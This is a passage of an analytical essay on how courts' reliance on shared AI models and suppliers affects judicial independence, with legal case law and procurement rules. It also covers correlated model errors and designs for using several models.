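| Due process, US Constitution | All American courts | Is the risk of bias too high, whatever the judge's real motives? |

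The two sets of international principles have the widest wording, covering influence "from any quarter or for any reason". *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026) quotes an Australian chief justice whose words appear in the commentary on the Bangalore Principles. He said that independence concerns "any influence that might tend" to make a judge less impartial, or that people might reasonably think has that effect. An AI supplier could have such an influence without intending to. But a litigant can't normally overturn a ruling by citing these principles alone.

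American constitutional law is binding but applies less well to suppliers. Article III does not cover state judges, or the magistrate and bankruptcy judges in the Northwestern survey, and its salary protection does not address a supplier changing a model. Due process covers every court and does not require proof of actual bias. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), a coal executive had spent $3 million to help elect a West Virginia judge, who then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The US Supreme Court held that the judge should have stepped aside, but in that case everyone knew who had spent the money and what he stood to gain.

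European Union law has gone further in requiring courts to be independent of private organisations. Italy's football federation banned two Juventus directors for 24 months over the club's transfer accounting, and they lost their challenges in the sports courts. An ordinary administrative court could award them compensation but could not annul the bans. In July 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that they must have access to a court that can annul the bans. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sports justice* (2026) explains that this court must be independent of pressure from the sports organisations.

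According to the Verwaltungsrichter:innen-Vereinigung's *EuGH* (2026), a summary by Austria's association of administrative judges, the protection covers indirect influence as well as instructions, and is not limited to influence from governments and parliaments, so a software company is not exempt just because it is private. However, the football federation had imposed the bans and wanted them to stand, while an AI supplier usually has no stake in the case before the judge.

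### When the government chooses the model

Polish courts already use software that a government minister controls to assign cases to judges, although it does not generate text. The justice ministry developed the software, a random number generator called SLPS. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* explains that neither judges nor parties can see its source code or check how easily someone could manipulate it. A Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice whether a judge could count as independent if SLPS had selected them after a colleague was released from the case.

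On 15 October 2026, the Court of Justice answered yes. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the answer covers cases in which the first judge asked to be released, even if that judge cannot challenge the reassignment. The court also said that the system should have transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people. This does not necessarily require publishing the source code. In an earlier, non-binding opinion, the court's Advocate General called for safeguards but did not directly address the secrecy of the code.

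Suppose a justice ministry buys one language model for all courts and writes a system prompt instructing it to open each asylum memo with the ministry's view of the applicant's country. This would fairly clearly violate EU law on judicial independence, because the ministry is outside the court, the government is the opposing party, and the instruction could steer the result. The law also covers indirect influence, so the ministry would not have to give any judge an order to violate it.

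The Polish ruling suggests that the ministry's role would not by itself make the courts dependent if the ministry only signs the contract and cannot see or change the prompts, searches or records. But the ruling concerned a number generator, and a language model's research memo, unlike a random draw, often contains an opinion about who should win. A language model would presumably need stronger safeguards, and the ruling does not settle what they should be.

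In the United States, Article III would be a serious obstacle to an executive agency that dictated the content of judges' research, but it does much less to limit pressure on a supplier. If an order like the one against Anthropic led a court vendor to switch models, judges would receive different answers but keep their tenure, pay and formal powers.

### When court leadership chooses the model

Giving the contract to the court instead of a ministry protects the institution, but not necessarily the individual judge. Croatian appeal courts, for example, had an internal procedure for keeping their rulings consistent. A panel could issue its decision only after a registrations judge who had not heard the case approved it, and a wider meeting of judges could adopt a legal position that the panel had to follow. In *Hann-Invest* (2024), the Court of Justice held that this procedure violated judicial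 independence. A court president who required judges to get approval before departing from a model's draft would create much the same problem.

Court leaders can also put pressure on judges through their caseloads. In another Polish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the situation of a judge after some of the judge's cases were reassigned to colleagues. The judge saw this as punishment for challenging another judge's appointment. Taking cases away from judges who rejected too many AI drafts would raise a similar concern.

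The law is less settled when judges do not have to use the model but have reasons to accept its drafts. A court might record how often each judge rejects the model's drafts and mention the figure when that judge is considered for promotion, or set targets that judges can meet only by accepting most drafts. Both could count as indirect influence under EU law, although the rulings above do not address such arrangements.

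Courts also disagree about whether it is a problem if a tool makes judges rule more alike. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with those in the United States, Britain and Australia. They argue that Chinese courts understand reliability as consistency across the whole system, maintained by central supervision, while common law courts look for accuracy in the individual case and leave the parties to contest it. Chinese courts could therefore consider a model successful because it produces similar rulings everywhere, while common law courts could treat that similarity as a reason for concern.

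### When the judge chooses alone

Judges who open personal ChatGPT accounts do so by their own choice. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, acknowledges an argument for leaving judges free to choose their own AI tools, since they already decide how to research precedents and weigh evidence. But Popotas thinks this discretion becomes risky with AI, because different tools could lead to unequal treatment of litigants and a private account could expose confidential deliberations. Many courts cannot afford an official system, and judges who had one might still prefer their own tools.

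Existing law deals with reliance on AI suppliers mainly through the judge's own duties. Under the Bangalore Principles, judges must decide from their own assessment of the facts and understanding of the law. A judge who copies a chatbot's answer without thinking about it breaches that duty, even if no one pressured them, but a judge who checks the answer and agrees with it does not.

These rules apply to each judge individually. If a thousand judges each freely choose the same model and check its answers with reasonable care, each has acted independently. No litigant in those cases could show a breach, even though the rulings might all share an error.

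### Pressure without a person behind it

Most of the modern European case law arose from open political conflict. An Irish judge's review (Murray, 2025) counts eight principles of EU law that had emerged by the start of 2025, mostly from disputes over Poland's judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights' *End of Adjournment in Polish “Rule-of-Law” Cases* (2026) reports about 1,600 pending cases on the same reforms. In these disputes, lawyers can usually identify the law, minister or council they believe compromised a judge.

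Sharp describes a simpler example of visible pressure. In 2023, she heard the appeal of an Englishwoman who had pleaded guilty to illegally ending her pregnancy. A group of doctors and academics had written to the sentencing judge and asked him not to jail her. Sharp's court called the letter inappropriate. But because the judge knew who had written it and what they wanted, he could consciously disregard it, which a judge cannot do with an instruction in a system prompt they have never seen.

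A litigant may not always need to prove intent. EU Law Radar points out that the test in a 2021 case about a Polish judge's appointment was whether people could reasonably doubt the judge's independence. That test would help a litigant who knew that a supplier could change a court's model but not whether it had.

The remedy in those cases is severe, however, because the national court may have to treat the judge's order as void. If courts applied the same remedy to a compromised AI model, thousands of rulings could lose their effect, including correct ones, so judges would have a strong reason to require more than a general suspicion.

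### Sharp's argument about system capture

Dame Victoria Sharp was president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court of England and Wales when she gave her lecture on 22 June 2026. Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that she spoke at Inner Temple in London and was due to retire that summer.

Sharp distinguishes assistance from influence. In her view, a judge may use AI to summarise material, translate it or find known authorities, if the judge remains responsible and protects accuracy and confidentiality. She worries less about crude mistakes than about an attractive phrase that "subtly narrows the judge's own analysis", and automation bias adds to her concern. She concludes that independence requires freedom from "hidden dependencies" that shape an answer before the judge has fully reasoned towards it.

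She also argues that these systems are not neutral, because the supplier's choices and commercial incentives affect their answers. A model designed for speed and settlement might give too little weight to public hearings, and one that the executive buys might reflect the executive's priorities even "without impropriety".

She uses the term "system capture" for what could happen if courts came to depend on a few proprietary systems that outsiders control and update invisibly. In her account, courts would drift into this gradually rather than be taken over suddenly, adopting standard prompts first, then standard summaries and risk scores, and eventually standard outcomes. They would look independent but could not inspect, challenge or control the technology that organised their information.

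Yet Sharp also says that "it would be irresponsible not to use AI". The Crown Court, which handles serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019, and 21,002 of them had been open for at least a year. In her view, underfunding also weakens independence, because it puts constant pressure on judges to do less than justice requires. AI could give judges more time for judging by helping to schedule hearings, prioritise cases, transcribe and translate, review disclosed documents and identify the issues.

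She opposes using AI as a substitute for public spending on judges, courtrooms and legal aid. If officials design, buy and evaluate the tools mainly for efficiency, she fears managerial goals will take priority over the courts' constitutional role. She wants to know how a system classifies cases as urgent or simple, and whether the parties have a chance to be heard.

Sharp warns about a possible future and gives no example of a court where it has happened. She also uses "capture" to mean more than an outside party's lasting ability to shape decisions. The drift she describes could happen without anyone wanting a particular result, so it describes a shared model's influence well but would be a difficult basis for a lawsuit. Some of the uses she supports also carry the risk she describes, because a tool that prioritises cases or identifies the issues affects what the judge looks at before any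 reasoning begins.

She defends sentencing guidelines in the same lecture, so she cannot be objecting to standardisation alone. English courts must follow the guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. An independent council publishes each guideline in draft and consults the public before issuing the final version. A system prompt could make sentences just as uniform even if no defendant, lawyer or member of parliament had read it.

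### The comparison with clerks, treatises and databases

Defenders of AI tools can reply that judges have always depended on other people's work. Since the late nineteenth century, American judges have found cases using headnotes (short summaries of points of law) and a classification system from West, a private publisher that Thomson Reuters now owns. West's editors decided how to divide the law into topics, and judges who used the index remained independent. Law clerks write many first drafts of opinions, and a large share of federal clerks come from a few law schools, so they may also have similar habits of thought.

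This history is a good argument that reliance on a private supplier can be proper. The argument is stronger for an AI tool that lists cases than for one that recommends a result. A treatise has a fixed text, which the losing side's lawyer can read and criticise. A database can change its rankings without notice, as Mart found, but it returns documents and the reader draws the conclusion.

A clerk gives a view on the actual dispute, but usually to one judge, who can ask why the memo omits a case. Asking a model to explain its output is less useful because, as Sharp notes, an explanation produced afterwards "is not necessarily the reason for the original output".

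The analogy is therefore weaker for tools that propose answers than for tools that only find documents, and it weakens further as more judges use the same tool. Modern research products do both on the same screen. A judge might type a question into Westlaw to look up cases and receive a confidently worded answer.

### What a judge may hand over

American courts have detailed rules for special masters, people whom a judge appoints to take evidence or propose findings in a complicated case. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a Chicago judge with a crowded docket had sent two long antitrust cases to a master. The US Supreme Court called this little less than "an abdication of the judicial function". Under that ruling, a backlog like the Crown Court's would not be enough to justify sending a case to a master.

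The current federal rule requires a judge to notify the parties before appointing a master and give them a chance to be heard. A master with a conflict of interest cannot serve unless the parties and the judge agree. The parties can object to the master's report, and the judge must then decide any disputed point of law afresh. Clerks work under looser rules. They must protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, but the parties do not see their memos and cannot object to them.

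The disclosure policies in Los Angeles and Riverside treat AI more like a clerk, since they let a judge edit an AI draft without disclosing that AI was used. That seems reasonable for a summary of a motion. But a tool that proposed a result for every prisoner's petition would be closer to a court-appointed master, without the notice, conflict check or right to object that come with a master's appointment.

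Under European human rights law, judges must be free to reject advice. In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because France's highest administrative court had asked the foreign minister what a treaty meant and treated his answer as binding. The same reasoning should apply if a court required its judges to adopt an AI model's interpretation of a statute.

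A judge who is free to reject an AI model's output but almost never does is hard to challenge. Judges rarely have to answer questions about how they reached a decision, and the US Supreme Court relied on that tradition in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) when it protected even a cabinet secretary from such questioning. A litigant therefore has little chance of proving that a judge signed a draft without thinking. Wisconsin's limits on the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing have a similar weakness, because a judge can satisfy them by giving other reasons for the sentence.

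Popotas suggests that judges should evaluate an AI recommendation as they would an expert's testimony. But the parties can cross-examine an expert, whereas they may not know that the AI recommendation exists. Popotas also warns that making judges personally liable for errors in AI-assisted rulings could push them to follow the tool's recommendations.

### When the supplier is a party

Thomson Reuters has sued Ross Intelligence, which built an AI tool for legal research and trained it on memos that drew on Westlaw's headnotes. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas granted partial summary judgment to Thomson Reuters and rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* notes that Bibas, an appeals judge, was sitting as a trial judge in Delaware and had largely denied summary judgment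 in 2023.

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, the court heard argument on 11 June 2026. It had not ruled by late July. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists two questions in the appeal: whether copyright can protect a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding, and whether fair use covers what Ross did.

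Suppose a judge hearing a case like this asks Westlaw's AI whether a one-sentence summary of a holding can be copyrighted. The plaintiff, which owns the tool, controls how it ranks the cases and may keep a record of the judge's question.

American law does not automatically disqualify a judge from a case in which the court's supplier is a party. A federal statute disqualifies judges who own a financial interest in a party, however small, but subscribing to a party's service does not create such an interest. The statute also disqualifies judges whose impartiality people might reasonably question. Ordinary use of Westlaw would probably not meet that test, partly because so many judges use it. Even if it did, the rule of necessity allows a judge to hear a case when every available judge would have the same conflict. The US Supreme Court applied that rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), a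 case about federal judges' own pay.

The rules on private communications fit more closely. Federal judges generally may not discuss a pending case with one side in the other's absence. They may get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, but only after telling the parties who the expert is and letting them respond. Thomson Reuters is not disinterested in its own lawsuit. If one of its lawyers had emailed the judge the same paragraph the AI tool produced, the judge could not have relied on it privately.

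But those rules concern communications between people. Searching Westlaw has not traditionally counted as communicating with its owner, Thomson Reuters, whose employees might never see the judge's question. It is unsettled whether a reasoned answer from a party's software should count as a communication from that party, and the question matters more now than when Westlaw returned only a list of cases.

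The rules for law clerks suggest a practical way to handle conflicts of interest involving AI vendors. In *Hunt v. American Bank & Trust* (1986), a federal appeals court said that when a clerk has a possible conflict, the clerk should be disqualified rather than the judge. By analogy, if using Thomson Reuters' AI created a possible conflict, the judge could keep the case and stop using the tool for it. A judge who had already used the tool could tell the parties and let them comment on any authorities it had supplied.

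Finding a neutral replacement would be harder. LexisNexis publishes its own case summaries and would also benefit from strong copyright protection for them. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which make general chatbots and face copyright suits, have reason to want a broad fair-use rule. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) compares the Ross case with those larger suits but stresses that Ross's tool did not generate text and competed directly with Westlaw.

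Thomson Reuters buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an answer in CoCounsel could combine Thomson Reuters's search results with a model from a company that wants the opposite ruling on fair use. For the disputed questions, judges may be safest working from the briefs and reading the cited cases in official reports.

### What the newer rules add

The UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, Margaret Satterthwaite, published a report on AI in judicial systems in July 2025. As Popotas summarises it, she supports a right to a human judge and wants the judiciary to be responsible for adopting any technology that could affect its decisions. She also wants the public to receive essential information about the systems courts adopt, which could limit suppliers' secrecy. Courts could follow these recommendations and still all independently choose the same supplier.

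Other international texts also leave much to the courts that apply them. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, addressed assistive technology in its Opinion No. 26 (2023), and UNESCO has issued guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals, but neither text is binding. Lim and Akdemir argue that the common vocabulary of texts such as the UNESCO guidelines can hide real disagreement. In common law courts, they say, "transparency" helps the parties contest a decision, while in China it makes the process visible to supervisors. A supplier that opened its records only to court administrators might satisfy the Chinese meaning without helping litigants contest a decision.

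The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, make them keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

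Some tools that judges use may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts certain systems that only perform a preparatory task, and a vendor could argue that a research memo is preparation for the judge's own assessment. General chatbots may also fall outside it, because the category depends on the supplier's intended purpose and OpenAI does not design ChatGPT specifically for judges. A court that adopts a general system for a high-risk purpose could take on the supplier's duties, but it would have little access to the technical information needed to fulfil them.

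Popotas worries that the authorities enforcing the Act could affect judicial independence. The Act addresses this by forbidding them to interfere with courts' judicial work. It has no equivalent rule on the influence of commercial suppliers, only general duties on risk, documentation and oversight.

The Act also doesn't limit how many courts can depend on one model. It comes closest in its separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which let regulators consider how widely businesses use a model when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk". If they decide it does, its developer must assess and reduce that risk. But the high-risk checks on court products apply to each system separately, so ten vendors could all pass with products that run on the same model.

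## How courts can buy or build for diversity, and what it achieves

No court system appears to require its judges to use more than one AI supplier or model. Brazil has unusually detailed binding rules on AI in courts, but none of their 47 articles contains such a duty. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the administration of Brazil's courts, issued them as *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The nearest provision is Article 38, which lets courts use commercial or open-source tools that guarantee technological "non-dependence" but does not explain how a court could achieve that.

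Article 23 directs courts to discourage separate development when another court already has a compatible system with the same purpose. This saves money but reduces diversity, because it leads more courts to use the same system.

Brazil's rules make concentration easier to measure. Every electronic case system that uses AI must list its models and their versions on its main screen, and courts must register their AI systems on a national platform called Sinapses. An official could use these records to count the courts that depend on the same model, while an official in the United States would have to ask the vendors.

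### What existing purchasing rules require

The most relevant American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to include contract terms that keep the cost of changing vendors from becoming prohibitive. Suitable terms include the right to move data and models elsewhere, help from the old vendor in passing on its knowledge, and clear prices and licences. The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025.

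The memo does not bind the courts because it uses the definition of an agency in U.S. Code's *§ 3502. Definitions*, which covers the executive branch and independent regulatory agencies. A court could copy the memo's terms voluntarily, but it would need to watch for an exemption for common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. The exemption depends on whether the product is widely sold to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The AI tool that federal judges reported using most is part of Westlaw, so a vendor could argue that it qualifies for the exemption.

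The memo also tells agencies to buy American AI where the law allows. This would limit a court worried about government pressure to companies that must all obey the same sanctions and orders.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, adds to these rules by setting out how agencies should carry out an executive order against what the order calls ideological bias in language models. Such purchasing rules could also influence courts. A developer might adjust a model to win agency contracts and then supply the same model to court vendors, although nobody has shown that this has changed an answer a judge received.

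The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, then issued its own AI contract language ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language took effect on 19 October 2026 and includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Federal courts can order through some of the agency's contracts, so the language may apply to those orders.

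American courts' own AI policies mostly cover confidentiality, checking and disclosure. Ho and Martin note that California's statewide rule lets an individual court prohibit generative AI in chambers altogether. But the rule does not require a court that allows AI to consider how many other courts use the same model.

Financial regulators have gone further. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to assess concentration before they sign a contract for technology that supports a critical function. This includes considering whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already have several contracts with it or with connected companies. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts and have a plan for leaving. They have to weigh the benefits of using different suppliers, but a strategy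 of using several is optional.

European supervisors can also designate a technology company as critical to the whole financial sector and then oversee it directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the UK, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers under a 2023 law, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators then set rules for them. No equivalent body checks whether many courts depend on the same supplier, and a single court would struggle to find out because it sees only its own contracts.

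All these rules aim to let courts switch suppliers, which is different from using several models. A court that can leave its vendor within a month has some protection against price rises, withdrawal of the product and lasting pressure. But if it uses only one model while it stays, an unnoticed error will still spread through its cases. A court could also use three models through one product and be unable to leave the company that sells it.

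### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Requiring three suppliers would not guarantee three independent answers. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when some proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and choosing among their outputs by vote. This works best if the versions fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs were for a simple anti-missile system and had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

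Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as you would expect from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

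Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, objected that the students had not followed the discipline it requires and that the programs had received too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only whether failures were independent, not whether writing several versions was worthwhile.

The published counts suggest that voting was worthwhile, but much less so than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. On average, a single program failed about 700 of the million tests. A majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37, assuming two failures always outvote one success. With independent failures, it would have failed about one. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of 19, while a buyer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

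AI developers probably start out less independent than the students did, because they train their models on much of the same text. If one training example in 10,000 involves a county's unusual probate rule, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. Doubling the sample reduces that chance to about 14 per cent. Retraining on the same data cannot fill such a gap, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A court might therefore gain more from giving its existing model the county's opinions than from paying for another supplier.

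A court can measure diversity directly by giving the candidate models the same questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. Even a small test, using 300 past questions, would be more informative than a list of company names. Two models that each get 5 per cent of the questions wrong would share about one error if their errors were independent, and about eight if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

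### Six ways to use more than one supplier

A court could respond to dependence in at least six ways, which differ in what they cost and who ends up in control.

| Design | Main cost | Effect on shared errors | Effect on outside influence | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product with several models | Usually part of the product's price | Depends on whether the models check one another | The vendor can replace a developer, but the court still depends on the vendor | Court vendor |
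| Different models for different cases | Testing and supporting each model | Each error reaches fewer cases | A steered model affects only its share of cases | Whoever assigns the models |
| A second model as a check | Staff time spent on disagreements | Catches errors the models do not share | Can expose steering of one model | Whoever defines a disagreement |
| A reserve supplier | A standby contract and regular tests | None until the court switches | Weakens threats to withdraw or raise prices | The office that manages contracts |
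| A platform run by the judiciary | A small technical team and model fees | Helps judges compare models | Limits what suppliers learn about judges | Judicial administrators |
| A court's own model | Millions of dollars, plus staff and computing | May put every court on one model | Removes a supplier's control over updates | Court leadership or the state |

### Several models in one product

Learned Hand's tool, which Los Angeles is testing, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A court that buys such a product needs to know how it divides the work among the models. If one model summarises the file, another finds the law and a third writes the draft, no model checks another.

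This arrangement can increase the number of drafts that contain an error. If each of three models makes a mistake in 5 per cent of cases, the mistakes are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, about 14 per cent of drafts will contain at least one mistake. If the mistakes always occurred in the same cases, the figure would be 5 per cent. Independent errors help when models answer the same question, because the court can compare their answers, but they lead to more faulty drafts when every step has to be right.

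The product still offers some protection if a developer raises its prices or loses the vendor's trust, because the vendor can switch to another developer's model. But the vendor makes that decision, and the court may not learn of it.

### Different models for different cases

A court could instead assign cases to models at random. If the models were equally accurate, the average number of errors would stay the same, but one model's mistake would affect only some of the cases that raise the same question. If a court had divided its car-accident cases evenly between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1's mistake about Wyoming law would have affected half of the claimants instead of all of them.

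Random assignment would also help a court detect drift or steering. Detecting a two-point difference in grant rates between two models takes about 9,800 decisions from each. A court system that split 40,000 motions a year between them would have that many in about six months. Both models would be used under the same precedents and with the same mix of lawyers over the same period, so a difference in grant rates would be much easier to attribute to the models.

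The benefit disappears quickly if the second model is weaker. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases in 100 groups, one model with a 5 per cent error rate produced an average of 500 wrong rulings a year, with a standard deviation of 218. Suppose the court gives half of each group to a second model with an 8 per cent error rate, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.46. The average then rises by 150, to 650, while the standard deviation falls only slightly, to about 209.

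Adding a legal publisher's product to a general model could involve such a trade-off. Ho and Martin report that in their group's work on state unemployment insurance laws, the Westlaw and Lexis tools scored 4 to 39 per cent worse than standard retrieval systems on a measure that counts both missed provisions and false ones.

Unequal treatment is a more serious objection. Two people with the same injury could receive different recommendations because their files were randomly assigned to different models. Some inequality of this kind already exists because courts assign cases at random to judges who disagree, but a judge gives reasons and takes responsibility for them. A litigant who learned that the other model would have recommended the opposite result would have a reasonable complaint, especially in a case that depends on value judgments. Courts could reduce the problem by assigning different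 models only for research tasks whose answers a clerk can check.

### A second model as a check

Running two models on every case avoids that inequality because every litigant gets the same treatment. If the models disagree, a person looks at the case. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

Suppose that each model errs in 5 per cent of cases and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to Chen's average for a general mix of questions. By the formula p² + r p(1 − p), both are wrong in

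0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.625 per cent of cases.

Suppose also that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, as Kim and colleagues found on the Helm leaderboard. The table compares the results for 10,000 cases with the results for two models whose errors are independent and whose wrong answers match a third of the time.

| Outcome | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
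|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,262 | 9,025 |
| One model wrong, so the court reviews the case | 475 | 950 |
| Both wrong with different answers, so the court reviews the case | 105 | 17 |
| Both wrong with the same answer, so the error passes | 158 | 8 |

With correlated errors, the check flags 580 cases, or 5.8 per cent. The first model was wrong in 500 cases, and the check misses 158 of those errors, or about 32 per cent. If the errors were independent, it would miss fewer than 2 per cent.

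The check is still useful. It would cut the error rate from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent if the reviewer always found the right answer, and to about 2.7 per cent if the reviewer were right in 80 per cent of the flagged cases. At half an hour per case, the reviews would take 290 hours, which would probably cost a court more than the second model.

When a judge can only grant or deny a motion, wrong answers always match, and more than half of the first model's errors would pass the check. The check would catch more errors if the court compared the steps towards the result, such as the date from which a limitation period runs.

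Two models may rarely disagree because they make the same errors, so a low number of disagreements doesn't show that the check is working. In this example, the independent models would flag 967 cases, far more than the correlated ones, and two copies of the same model would flag almost none. A court therefore also needs to examine some cases in which the models agree. A random sample of 300 such cases would contain about five errors.

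A second model can also reveal a bad update or deliberate steering if the change affects only one of the two. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro would have given conflicting answers in every Wyoming case, and a court would have noticed within days. The comparison would not reveal an instruction the court vendor had put into both system prompts, or a relevant case its search had left out for both models.

Comparing two long memos is harder than comparing two dates. A court could use a third model to compare them, but that model might miss a difference or treat a harmless change of wording as a disagreement. Whoever sets the threshold for what counts as a disagreement has some power over the outcome, because the threshold determines which litigants' cases a person reviews more closely.

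### A supplier in reserve

A reserve supplier is meant to keep the court working if the main supplier withdraws, and to make a threat to withdraw less effective. It does not reduce errors while it is on standby.

The reserve system has to be ready to use. The International Criminal Court took about eleven months to leave Microsoft's software after its plan became public, and a trial court could not wait that long for research and drafts. Staff would need to keep prompts, test questions and data in a form the reserve system can use, and run that system on real tasks several times a year.

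The reserve must also survive whatever stops the main supplier. A second American company would offer little protection against American sanctions, and after ProcoliX's withdrawal a court could not count on a European company either. A court could store an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier could withdraw it. The model might perform less well than the main one, but judges would still have a working tool.

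### A platform that the courts run

Ho and Martin propose an "AI playground", in which the judiciary runs the interface, accounts and rules while the models stay on their suppliers' computers. Judges could put the same question to several models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the results with ordinary research. The platform would record which model and version gave each answer. It would start with public records only, and is meant to let courts learn about AI before they rely on it in live cases.

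Their cost estimate comes from a similar platform that Stanford built by lightly modifying LibreChat, an open-source interface. It needs one or two full-time engineers, one part-time employee and some contractors. Model fees are in the tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people, or at most about $2.50 each. The cost per judge could be much higher, because many people at Stanford may hardly use the platform, and an AI agent that reads thousands of documents costs more than a short chat.

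The playground would guard against some kinds of influence better than a personal account does. If every query came from one judicial account, a supplier could not easily tell which judge had sent it. Ho and Martin also want contracts to limit suppliers' ability to give courts a different product from the one other customers get.

Its effect on shared errors is less certain. Judges who can choose among several models may all choose the same one, because it is the default or because colleagues recommend it. The platform also lacks the publishers' large legal databases, so judges would probably keep using Westlaw and Lexis to find cases.

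An existing sandbox for American court staff shows that a shared platform is not necessarily diverse. NCSC's *AI sandbox* describes a service of the National Center for State Courts that lets judges and staff experiment while their data stays in the centre's protected Microsoft cloud. Its main tool is based on ChatGPT, but users can try different language models, and they receive a warning if they leave the secure area for a commercial product. A consortium of the centre and the Thomson Reuters Institute created the sandbox, so the largest supplier in the federal survey is connected to the place where many court staff may first try AI.

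A playground would give judicial administrators power over judges' use of AI, because they would choose the models, write the standing instructions and hold the records of what judges asked. Ho and Martin want judges and clerks to discuss failures and useful methods in regular sessions, which would help courts spot shared errors. But a judge might hesitate to explore an unpopular argument if the court's leaders could read the question. To protect judges' independence from those leaders, a court could show them only usage totals and let each judge decide who sees their history.

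### A court's own model

South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a sentencing model and training it on the courts' internal data. According to Ho and Martin, the project has cost more than $7 million. They doubt that American courts could do the same, because those courts already struggle with staff shortages and basic document management. A court running a model on its own computers would have to use an open one. Open models may be less capable than the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, although the gap appears to be closing.

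Brazil's courts have built a range of their own tools. The country had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and each judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. Ferrari describes four generative systems there:

- ASSIS drafts decisions for judges of the Rio de Janeiro state court.
- ChatJT helps labour judges write rulings in line with prevailing precedents.
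- Logos prepares draft rulings at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for matters outside the constitution.
- MARIA writes summaries and headnotes for the Supreme Court.

With four systems in four parts of the judiciary, an error in one will not necessarily spread to the others. Within each part, however, the tools may reduce variety, since consistency is among the aims of both ChatJT and Logos. A court can also build a tool around a language model from an outside supplier. The Brazilian rules account for this by requiring a court that cannot share a system's code to name the models inside it, along with their versions and suppliers.

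These tools move power from companies towards the bodies that run the courts. The CNJ created a national committee that can reclassify a system's level of risk, order audits and restrict commercial tools. Judges and court officials have votes on the committee, while representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may only speak.

The rules also protect individual judges. An AI system must not bind them to its answer, and they must be able to change anything it produces. But the rules classify software that detects departures from usual patterns of decisions as low-risk, provided it does not replace human assessment. Courts may use this software to make their case law more uniform, but court leaders could also use it to find out which judges depart from the pattern most often. Ferrari does not report anyone using it that way.

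In China, central control is part of the purpose of court AI. More than 3,000 local courts handle about 30 times as many cases as in 1978, with roughly three times as many judges. Ferrari describes national software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, as well as a national AI model for judicial work. Lim and Akdemir write that Chinese judges have embraced AI as a way to standardise, while common law judges tend to see it as a threat to their authority over precedent.

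A national model would largely free Chinese courts from foreign suppliers, but it could spread one error or one instruction through the whole system. Its owner would be part of the state, which is sometimes a party to cases in those courts. A litigant in dispute with the government might be safer if the court used a model from a foreign company with no interest in the case.

A court's own model might be most useful as a second check on a commercial one. If it were trained on court records that no company has, its mistakes could differ more from those of commercial models, which would make it a better check. A court would have to test this, because many such models are built on the same few open-weight models.

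### Terms to put in the contract

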